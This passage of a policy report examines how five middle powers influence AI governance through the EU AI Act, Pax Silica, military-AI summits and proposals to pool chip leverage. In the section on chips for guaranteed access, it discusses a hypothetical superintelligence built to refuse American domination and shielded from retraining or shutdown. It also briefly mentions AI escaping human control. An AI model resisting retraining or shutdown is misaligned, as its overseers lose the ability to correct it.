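Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body in the Schwab study, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Developers of such models must assess the risks, test the models adversarially and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information, run its own evaluations, require changes, and restrict a model or remove it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

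The Netherlands therefore has a more direct route to influence over frontier models than the other four states, through its EU membership rather than ASML. Its share of the EU's influence is small, since the Dutch are about 4 per cent of the EU's population and the AI Office answers to the Commission. Heijmans and colleagues add that the Netherlands still lacks a government-wide structure for AI policy, which makes that share harder to use.

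European rules could spread if other governments copy them or companies apply them everywhere. Copying has been limited. Schwab and colleagues find that other jurisdictions have borrowed the Act's high-risk category, but none has adopted its category for general-purpose models by name. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted comparable duties for developers, but none of the bills has passed.

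Whether companies will apply EU rules worldwide depends on what the rules make them change. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of the argument. Christoph (2026) argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe, at little cost. The EU's data-protection law, by contrast, made companies rebuild systems that they then used everywhere. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that a separate model for each market would be expensive.

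Both can be right about different rules. Let *S* be the yearly cost of maintaining a separate European version, *R* the company's revenue outside the EU, and *m* the share of that revenue it would lose by making the European change everywhere. The company keeps a single version if

m × R < S

Suppose a separate EU version costs $100 million a year, and making the change worldwide would lose a company 1 per cent of its revenue outside the EU. A company earning $5 billion outside the EU would lose $50 million, so it would make the change worldwide. A company earning $50 billion there would lose $500 million, so it would build the separate version. EU rules may therefore spread less as AI companies grow, except where the change would lose them few customers. Extra testing before release is a likely exception, because a company that has found a dangerous flaw has little reason to fix it only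 for Europeans.

A company can also avoid a country's rules by withholding its models there. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. But Europe is a rich market, and the Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* argues that a company can dismiss one country's concerns much more easily than a whole bloc's.

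Leicht is more pessimistic. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed the Act, that enforcing it against American developers is politically fragile, and that Washington will not let others govern its AI industry. EU technology rules used to spread partly because few politicians elsewhere paid attention to them, but AI gets too much attention for that to happen again. Leicht wants middle powers to focus on how people use AI within their borders. Schwab and colleagues reply that most already do.

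The record so far gives considerable support to Leicht's doubts. The detailed requirements are in a voluntary code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it, and Meta refused to sign. The EU has not yet published the technical standards for general-purpose models that would give companies a firm way to show compliance. The AI Office is also understaffed. But the doubts concern enforcement more than the law itself, which still gives European officials powers over frontier models that no other government in the study has.

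A country that tests models well but has no power over developers could make use of the EU AI Office's powers. Schwab and colleagues suggest that governments share their records of serious incidents with the office, which can then question the developer. Singapore could share its test results in the same way. The office would have the strongest grounds to act on a flaw that also endangered Europeans, such as an agent that leaks passwords. It would have less reason to pursue a safeguard that fails only in Malay, which is the kind of problem other countries' institutes are least likely to look for.

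## Agreements the five states sign and those they are left out of

The five states have signed many joint texts on AI since 2023, but hardly any are legally binding. The lists of signatories still show which governments took part in the talks and sometimes which of them drafted the text.

### The texts compared

| Text | Binding? | Israel | Singapore | Taiwan | Netherlands | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
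| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | No | First signatory | First signatory | Attends without signing | Joined June 2026 | Joined January 2026 |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not among the first ten | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
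| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| APEC AI initiative, 2025 | No | Not a member | Yes | Yes, as "Chinese Taipei" | Not a member | Not a member |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Yes, on those that ratify it | Signed | No | No | Through the EU | No |
| US declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | No | Abstained | For | No vote | For | Abstained |
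| UN panel and dialogue on AI, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Excluded | Yes | Yes |

The one treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Countries that ratify it must make sure their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Israel is not a Council of Europe member, but it took part in the negotiations and signed on the first day, in September 2024. The EU signed on behalf of its members. The treaty leaves out national defence, and each country may choose how to address private companies, so it puts little direct pressure on frontier developers.

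The summit declarations have moved away from safety. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments warned that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. The Paris declaration of February 2025 was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, and Israel did not sign either. More than 80 governments and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. They could all agree because it commits them to very little, so we can learn almost nothing about any of the five states from its signature.

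Two UAE organisations, G42 and the state institute that develops Falcon, were among the sixteen that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety plans for their most powerful models. None of the other four states had a company on that list.

### What Pax Silica asks and offers

Pax Silica is the agreement most closely tied to the industries that make these states important. The US State Department launched it on 12 December 2025 under Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) lists the first signatories as Japan, the United States, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. The Netherlands and the UAE attended without signing, and Taiwan was a special guest, according to Asia Times. The UAE signed in January 2026. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August.

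Under the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members intend to strengthen their screening of foreign investment, reduce "excessive dependencies", and act against dumping and overcapacity. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce one another's rules on sensitive technology. China is plainly the main concern, though the text does not mention it. In return, members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, and they hope to work together on technologies including frontier models. Singapore's digital ministry called the declaration non-binding two days after signing it (MDDI, 2025).

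That sentence about access is the closest thing any of the five has to a written American promise of frontier models. It did not help in the June cut-off, although Israel and Singapore had been members for six months and the UAE for five.

The material benefits are small so far. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid, about two days of ASML's revenue, into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or officials had spent. The department has also offered up to $50 million for a system that would use AI to check cargo, starting in Panama, so that trusted shipments of AI equipment clear customs faster. This could help Singapore, which has a large port and a smuggling problem.

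At its second summit in June, the initiative expanded from supply chains to regulation. The United States launched a statement on "AI Opportunity", whose signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg told the summit that governments should not see AI primarily "through the lens of restriction", as IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reports. ITIF counts 35 signatories, and Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) confirms that the UAE is one.

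By August, the State Department had drafted a letter telling those 35 governments to choose between the American coalition and China's rival framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). The choice would be awkward for the UAE, which belongs to BRICS alongside China, and worse for Singapore, which wants both powers to trust its AI tests and so cannot easily side with one.

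### Why the Netherlands joined

The Netherlands signed Pax Silica on 23 June 2026, while its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was lobbying Congress against the MATCH Act. The government said it had waited to move together with its European partners, and the European Commission signed for the EU the same day, according to Gore-Langton. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) quotes Sjoerdsma as saying that membership would strengthen the Dutch trading position.

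Helberg presents Pax Silica as an alternative to policies that stress "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the technology a country depends on. The Dutch cabinet had just acted to protect such control in late May, when it blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company that runs the government's login system, because it feared that US law could be used to reach data in the Netherlands. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

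The Netherlands could sign anyway because the declaration contained no obligations and so left Dutch licensing law and the Solvinity decision unchanged. For the same reason, it gave the Netherlands no commitment to hold Washington to, and by early December the bill against ASML was closer to becoming law than it had been in June.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a more detailed text at a Pax Silica "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain, according to the photo caption in Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*.

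The declaration lists two kinds of asset for signatories to protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises them from the State Department's release. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor military advantages or "undue economic leverage". Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. The infrastructure list matters most to Singapore and the UAE, which run some of the world's busiest ports and could face American requests about much more than chips.

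The signatories proposed five working groups, on:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of the technology itself

The declaration does not impose tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). It also has no common list of controlled goods. Each government would have to decide on any restrictions later, and the working groups are the most likely place for the United States to ask for them.

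The Chinese government still objected. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising the supply chain. Signing therefore annoyed Beijing and won Singapore little credit in Washington, which imposed the new chip licence requirement on it four days later.

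### Why the Netherlands and Taiwan are missing

The ten governments that signed at the retreat are the seven that launched Pax Silica and the three that joined in the following two months, Qatar, the UAE and India. The Netherlands did not sign, and neither did Sweden, which joined in March, or Finland, which joined in April. This suggests that the Dutch absence reflects the order of joining at least as much as any objection.

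European politics may also explain the Dutch delay. The Financial Times expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within days, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some EU members worried that the American rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to make its own technology policy. The Dutch government had already waited for its European partners once, in June. No public evidence shows that it had signed by early December, when its dispute with Washington over ASML was at its worst, so the delay may have become deliberate.

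Taiwan is absent for a different reason, as it has never been a full member. It took part in the June summit as a non-signatory. The State Department told Taiwan's news agency that the island's advanced manufacturing plays a key role in the AI revolution, according to TechNews 科技新報's *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026). Taiwan probably stays off the list because none of the ten San Francisco signatories has formal diplomatic relations with it, and signing beside it would bring a dispute with Beijing over whether it is a state.

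Taiwan is not a member of Pax Silica, but in January 2026 it signed a separate joint statement with the United States on Pax Silica and economic security. This gives it much of what the members have, since the Pax Silica declaration is not binding on them either. But it gives Taiwan no part in drafting what the whole group adopts, and members would settle the details of rules for chip factories in the working groups.

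### Military AI, a process that the Dutch started

On one subject, military AI, the Netherlands has done more than sign agreements. In February 2023 it hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, with South Korea as co-host. Governments had argued for years in Geneva about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, but they had no forum for other military uses of AI, such as analysing intelligence, planning operations or recommending targets.

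About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's "call to action". They agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions made with AI and that military staff need to understand the systems they use. The call did not ban anything. At the same summit, the United States launched its own declaration on military AI, which goes into more detail on testing and oversight.

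South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. Its "Blueprint for Action" was more specific and included a passage on keeping human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sixty-one governments endorsed it, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final text. The Netherlands signed, but the United States and China did not.

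As a middle power, the Netherlands could choose the subject, invite the participants and write a first draft that both great powers accepted, but it could not keep them involved as the commitments became more precise and American policy changed. Dutch leverage over chips appears to have played no part. The Netherlands offered a host city known for international law, money for the meeting, and a subject that no other body was covering.

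The Dutch and South Korean governments also took the subject to the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted their resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and a follow-up resolution in 2025 arranged discussions in Geneva. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so they put military AI on the UN's agenda but do not bind governments.

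Israel's position is the furthest from the Dutch one. It attended the summit in The Hague but did not endorse the call to action. It later endorsed the American declaration, which suggests that it objects less to principles than to processes that might lead to a treaty. Israel argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. It abstained on the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, as the UAE did, and in 2025 it voted against a later one alongside the United States and Russia.

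Israel has practical reasons for signing fewer of the REAIM texts on military AI. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2023 and 2024 that the army had used AI systems to suggest large numbers of targets in Gaza. The army replied that human analysts check each target. Other armies study how Israel fights, so its practice may affect military AI more than the REAIM texts do.

### The United Nations and Taiwan's missing seat

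In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, without a vote, created two bodies on civilian AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can speak. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

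An advisory body of 39 experts that the secretary-general set up in 2023 proposed the panel and the dialogue. Its members included Omar Al Olama, the Emirati AI minister; He Ruimin, a Singaporean official; Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament; and Ran Balicer, an Israeli health researcher. Taiwan was the only one of the five states without a national in the group.

Taiwan's exclusion from the UN dates from 1971, when General Assembly Resolution 2758 gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The resolution does not mention Taiwan, and the Dutch parliament declared in a 2024 vote that it does not settle Taiwan's status. Beijing says it does, and has enough support in UN agencies to keep Taiwan out of them. Taiwan also has no vote in the International Organization for Standardization, whose committees write technical standards for managing AI.

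Taiwan cannot speak in the Global Dialogue, though Kenya and Costa Rica can. The gap between its industrial importance and its formal standing is wider than in any of the other four states.

Taiwan relies on three kinds of substitute for the agreements it is left out of. The first is the few organisations that admit it as an economy rather than a state. In 2025 the leaders of APEC's 21 member economies, including the United States, China and Taiwan, adopted an AI initiative running to 2030, one of very few AI texts that all three have accepted. But the arrangement depends on the host. China chaired the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, where Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, represented President Lai Ching-te. Scholars warned afterwards that great-power diplomacy could still leave Taiwan out of decisions that affect it, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as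 Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026).

The second substitute is bilateral agreements, and the third is industry bodies, where companies take part under their own names. Industry bodies have given Taiwan real influence. In 2022 SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials, published a cybersecurity standard for factory machines that a Taiwanese-led group had written. Suppliers that want to sell to TSMC have a strong reason to follow it. But the standard covers equipment, and Taiwan has no comparable means of influencing what AI developers must test or disclose.

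### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

The Netherlands was the only one of the five to sign the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Nine governments signed it, along with nine companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". They also promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments and developers agreed to publish test results in a standard format.

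Of the texts signed by one of the five, the Paris Call comes closest to the rules for frontier models. It is weaker because Google, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers and the American and Chinese governments did not sign it. CeSIA, a French safety group, argues that it lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The UAE and dozens of other countries joined a separate French-led declaration at the same time, on protecting children from AI (The National, *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, 2026).

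Britain wants to go further during its 2027 G20 presidency. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026).

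There is no public sign that any of the five has taken a position on the compact yet. To join the G20 talks, they would need an invitation from the host, as the Netherlands, Singapore and the UAE had from India in 2023. The Netherlands could also take part through the EU's seat. The Dutch government has already accepted much of the compact's substance by signing the Paris Call alongside Britain. Israel and Taiwan are less likely to be invited.

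### Did any of them change a text?

The Netherlands is the clearest case, since it drafted the first call to action on military AI and co-wrote the UN resolutions that followed. Singapore has a similar record in South-East Asia. It led the work on the ASEAN guide to AI governance and ethics, which the regional organisation's ten member governments adopted in 2024 and which draws heavily on a framework Singapore had published for its own companies. The guide and the framework are both voluntary and deal more with users of AI than with developers of frontier models.

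The evidence is thinner for the texts written in Washington. The December 2025 declaration, as printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, includes a paragraph praising President Trump's call for American economic leadership that is missing from a later copy from the Lithuanian government. Someone evidently wanted it removed, plausibly the Europeans who joined in 2026. No published source connects the removal to the Netherlands, and it did not change what members promise.

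Israel may have influenced the Council of Europe convention during the negotiations, but the best-known compromise, which lets each country decide how to cover private companies, followed pressure led by the United States.

Israel and the UAE have tried to shape Pax Silica through proposals of their own. Israel proposed to use its experience in cybersecurity and defence technology to protect the other members' infrastructure, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израиль подписал международную декларацию о защите критически важных технологий* (2026). At the June summit, the UAE made a more specific proposal, which Middle East AI News describes as a platform that would let others verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised.

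If Washington adopted the Emirati design, other buyers might have to meet a standard written in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would gain a small say in how the United States enforces its chip rules, but not in what the rules are. It would also have to open its own data centres to the same checks.

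## Proposals to pool leverage

The five states have signed agreements that encourage them to consult one another, but none that commits them to withhold chips, machines or market access together. A small state that threatens a great power alone risks failure and punishment, so several writers want middle powers to make threats and offers jointly.

### What a second supplier adds

Under the substitution formula, two countries that withdraw supply together can raise a buyer's cost more than one country acting alone. Suppose each supplies 45 per cent of an input that is hard to replace (*s* = 2). If one withdraws, the buyer's cost rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.55, or 1.8. If both withdraw, it rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10. If the input is easier to replace (*s* = 5), the factors are only 1.16 and 1.78.

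By the same numbers, such a pact is fragile. If both countries have withdrawn, the return of either one cuts the buyer's cost from 10 to 1.8, which reverses 91 per cent of the increase. The return of the other cuts it only from 1.8 to 1. The buyer should therefore be willing to pay the first supplier to return ten times as much as the second.

The formula describes suppliers of the same input, and the five states mostly supply different ones. ASML and TSMC work at successive stages of production, so if either stopped for long enough, stopping the other as well would do little more damage. Taiwan's natural partner is South Korea, where Samsung also makes leading-edge chips, and the Netherlands' is Japan, where Nikon and Canon also make lithography machines. If ASML sold 85 per cent of a type of DUV machine and the Japanese companies another 14 per cent, a Dutch withdrawal would multiply the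 cost by 6.7 and a joint withdrawal would multiply it by 100.

States at different stages can still gain by sharing the losses from retaliation. A government that expects others to cover part of its losses is more likely to carry out a threat, so the target assigns a higher probability (*p*) to the threat being carried out.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most drastic proposal is for middle powers to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every intellectual task. The paper *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* starts from the premise that AI able to automate its own research would either give its owner a lead that nobody could close or escape human control, perhaps causing human extinction. Middle powers can neither win such a race nor stop it alone. The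 plan has five steps:

1. Governments sign a treaty that takes effect once its members have at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population.
2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software, and limit imports of AI services from countries outside the treaty.
3. They agree in advance which kinds of AI research are too dangerous and what penalty each would bring, from tighter export controls through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation.
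4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.
5. As more countries join, staying out becomes more costly. Eventually one superpower joins, which leaves the other isolated.

The population condition is the harder one to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 30 per cent of world GDP but only about 9 per cent of the world's people, so the treaty would need India or several other populous countries. The five states have less than 1 per cent of the world's people and under 4 per cent of its GDP. They would matter because of their chokepoints, which do not count toward the threshold. The treaty could take effect without Taiwan and the Netherlands, but its controls on hardware would then do little.

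The plan also needs a way to check compliance, and its drafters point to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in charge from the start. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold, and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor.

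These limits would apply to models well below the frontier. Training an early version of Singapore's SEA-LION took roughly 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so Singapore would have needed approval for it. The UAE could run existing models in Abu Dhabi under inspection but could not host the training of new frontier models.

Taiwan and the Netherlands would have a larger part in enforcement, because the coalition would track new chips as factories make them and control exports of chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that another country might catch up in a couple of years.

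That does not guarantee the suppliers a vote. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and Scher and colleagues expect that it may admit states with specific leverage over AI development. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China. Washington can already restrict what TSMC and ASML sell, so it may see little need to give their governments a seat in return.

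*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares such plans with the proposals for international control of atomic energy, which have long faced similar obstacles. It suggests that governments may find it easier to channel AI development than to restrict it, and that an important first step is to bring Chinese experts into existing safety forums. Singapore has started doing this.

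### Chips in return for guaranteed access

Forethought assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, but that the United States needs its allies to beat China. Under its proposal, middle powers would keep supplying and supporting the United States in return for frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they would sell their chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that few politicians would consider this today.

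Under the proposal, countries would seek access to AI rather than a model of their own, for economic reasons. AI creates value when combined with factories, workers and expertise, most of which are outside the United States, and the makers of a general-purpose technology often keep only a small share of the gains. A country with dependable access might therefore stay prosperous indefinitely. Governments could strengthen their claim to access by buying large stakes in AI companies once the companies go public.

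The United States may lose little by granting the request. Suppose it would lose 100 if its suppliers cut it off (*L*) and 5 if it guaranteed them access (*D*). Under the condition *p* × *L* > *D*, it should agree if it thinks the chance of a cut-off (*p*) is above 5 per cent. But it would lose much more by guaranteeing access to a model like Mythos, which officials see as dangerous, and governments have had the most trouble getting such models.

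Forethought also worries that the United States could break the deal once it had superintelligence and no longer needed foreign chips. One remedy is a "kill switch" that would let allies destroy American data centres if they lost access. This would also make the data centres easier for enemies to destroy, and Iran's attacks in the Gulf show that this is a practical concern.

Another remedy is to build the superintelligence so that it refuses to help the United States dominate its allies. Forethought notes that this would bind the United States only if Americans could not retrain the system or switch it off. The United States would in effect be permanently giving military and political power to an AI, and other countries would struggle to verify that the United States had done so.

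### A joint frontier project

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, rejects relying on American models. The essay, published days after the June cut-off, assumes that the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and that no ally can rely on the US government for access to them. If both hold, a country needs a share in a frontier developer of its own. Leicht estimates that a coalition could build one for about $500 billion over four years.

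| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep voters on side, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff, including 150 senior researchers | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
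| American AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht allows for 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, but 3 million chips would need 7.5 gigawatts at the 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator calculated earlier. The cost still fits, since 7.5 gigawatts would cost $285 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. Leicht told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion.

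The most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Leicht would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts they would join reliably, because they depend on the United States for security. Of the five states, only the Netherlands would be a full member, through the EU. If members paid in proportion to GDP, the Dutch share would be roughly $26 billion, or about half a per cent of Dutch GDP each year. Other states could pay for guaranteed access without full voting rights, which might suit Singapore and the UAE.

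Leicht calls the project's defence a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked accelerator sales to the project, the coalition would withhold EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory chips. The threat is aimed partly at Nvidia, which needs those inputs, likes having many customers and has influence in the White House.

ASML sells EUV machines to chip makers, not to Nvidia, so stopping sales would first hurt TSMC and therefore Taiwan, which is not in the coalition. The effect would also be slow, whereas a US ban on accelerators would stop the project's next delivery at once.

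Leicht does not expect governments to attempt any of this and accepts that some readers will take the price as proof that it could never work. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj worries that the essay may become an argument for doing nothing. Leicht rejects cheaper versions, arguing that a developer a few months behind adds little if countries can import the best models and does not solve the problem if they can't. This is too strict for defence and cybersecurity, where a slightly older model under a government's own control is still useful after access to foreign models is cut off. Downloaded open weights could serve some of the same purposes for far less money.

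### Pooled models and public purchasing

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a less confrontational approach. No middle power can match the United States or China in every part of AI, so each should keep enough alternatives that dependence does not become subordination. Under what the paper calls "modular sovereignty", countries would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres, testing and some datasets, and keep control of how they use the results at home.

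The coalition would concentrate on AI for machines and industry, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong there, with 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore recommends competing in hospitals, power grids, ports and telecommunications, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as its price.

Most of the influence would come from purchasing. Members would promise a fixed share of their public spending in certain categories for a set period and open those tenders to one another's companies. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. One per cent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Suppliers could borrow against such orders, as Airbus did against its launch orders. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European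 cloud initiative that had a standards association but little capital and no single organisation responsible for a product.

There is also a precedent for opening a purchasing scheme to outsiders. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* points out that Canadian defence companies can now bid for contracts under SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence-buying programme.

Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots backed by 44 companies and organisations, and adding South Korea and Europe. Countries and companies would get access in proportion to their contributions. The full programme would cost several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings acknowledges that existing European instruments can provide only tens of billions.

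### What the five would have to do

| State | Treaty against superintelligence | Chips for access | Joint frontier project | Pooled purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Restrict chip-design work for American owners; could lose the employers and US military support | Has few chips of its own to offer | At most, pays for access | Sells cybersecurity products; loses little |
| Singapore | Limits the American AI services on which its strategy depends | Has nothing scarce to withhold | Pays for access; risks its chip licences | Offers testing; may pay more for systems |
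| Taiwan | Stops supplying American AI companies; risks US protection | Threatens to supply China; same risk | Left out, but harmed if ASML stops deliveries | Sells chips and servers; loses little |
| Netherlands | Stops ASML sales that serve outsiders; loses most of its market | Threatens to reopen sales to China | Pays about $26 billion and puts ASML at risk | Reserves some public spending; may pay more |
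| United Arab Emirates | Ends the American project in Abu Dhabi | Offers sites and capital, as it already does | Pays for access; risks its licences | Invests or buys; may annoy Washington |

The first three proposals would require the most from Taiwan and the Netherlands, either as members or because the plans depend on their factories. Pooled purchasing would require the least from all five. It is also the easiest for Taiwan to join, because Taiwan already belongs to the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement as a customs territory, which avoids the question of whether it is a state. But Brookings names none of the five as a founder, except the Netherlands as part of Europe.

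### Retaliation by the United States

Leicht told Reed that Washington could respond by cutting off chips and the AI agents that write much of a developer's code, imposing tariffs on unrelated goods, sharing less intelligence or giving less help for Europe's security. Leicht sees no remedy within AI policy for pressure outside AI, and says that countries need more power in general.

The anti-superintelligence treaty has members impose penalties together, so that any retaliation falls on all of them. This only works if the United States treats them as a group, but it can set a different tariff for each country, so members would need to compensate any government it singled out. Money could make up for a tariff, but no coalition member could replace the weapons the United States supplies to Israel and Taiwan, or its troops in the Emirates.

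Leicht replies that, on chips, the project needs very little from Washington. Washington would only have to keep allowing a sale that Nvidia wants to make, and it would probably expect the project to fail. This is plausible for the project's early stage, but Leicht also expects officials to have second thoughts once it begins to succeed, and the cost of giving in (*D*) would then be much higher.

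Brookings expects new licence conditions on accelerators, pressure through security relationships and possibly chip tariffs. It recommends stockpiles, a mix of suppliers and software that can move from one supplier to another. It advises against using Europe's and East Asia's positions in the chip supply chain to exert pressure, because that would invite the confrontation the plan aims to avoid.

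Even this plan might conflict with Pax Silica. The draft State Department letter reported in August would bar members from belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Brookings points out that the draft never mentions China, so officials could also apply it to a coalition of allies.

In the dispute over ASML, the EU's trade commissioner backed the Dutch position, but no member state offered to share ASML's losses or publicly proposed a countermeasure. If EU members, who share a market and a trade policy, did not do more for the Netherlands, a looser group is unlikely to do more for Taiwan.

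### Side deals

The United States could also reward a member for leaving. Leicht thinks it might offer Britain large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls, and doubts that Britain would refuse. The Netherlands would be another obvious target, because Washington could drop the MATCH Act's restrictions on ASML. The UAE already has a bilateral deal that it would not want to lose. Bremmer (2026) warns that if middle powers fail to act, the United States and China will fix such arrangements in place across the developing world, making their dominance much harder to check.

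The proposals try to discourage members from leaving in different ways. The anti-superintelligence treaty would use trade restrictions, which harm outsiders more as membership grows but do little to deter members from leaving in the early years, when outsiders still have most of the market. Leicht wants members to irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start. Brookings would end a defector's access to shared computing, models and public tenders.

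Leicht's method is probably the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the project already being useful, but it would also make governments more reluctant to join. The Brookings proposal would let members keep their own partnerships with American or Chinese companies, as long as they did not divert shared assets or weaken the coalition's security. A member that accepted a data centre from Washington would not have to leave, so members would have fewer reasons to defect.

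### Taiwan and the foreign direct product rule

Forethought includes Taiwan among the countries it has in mind but does not address Taiwan's reliance on American protection. Taiwan cannot convincingly threaten to supply China's AI industry, because China claims the island and the United States provides Taiwan's weapons. Without Taiwan, the threat rests mainly on Dutch and Japanese equipment and South Korean chips.

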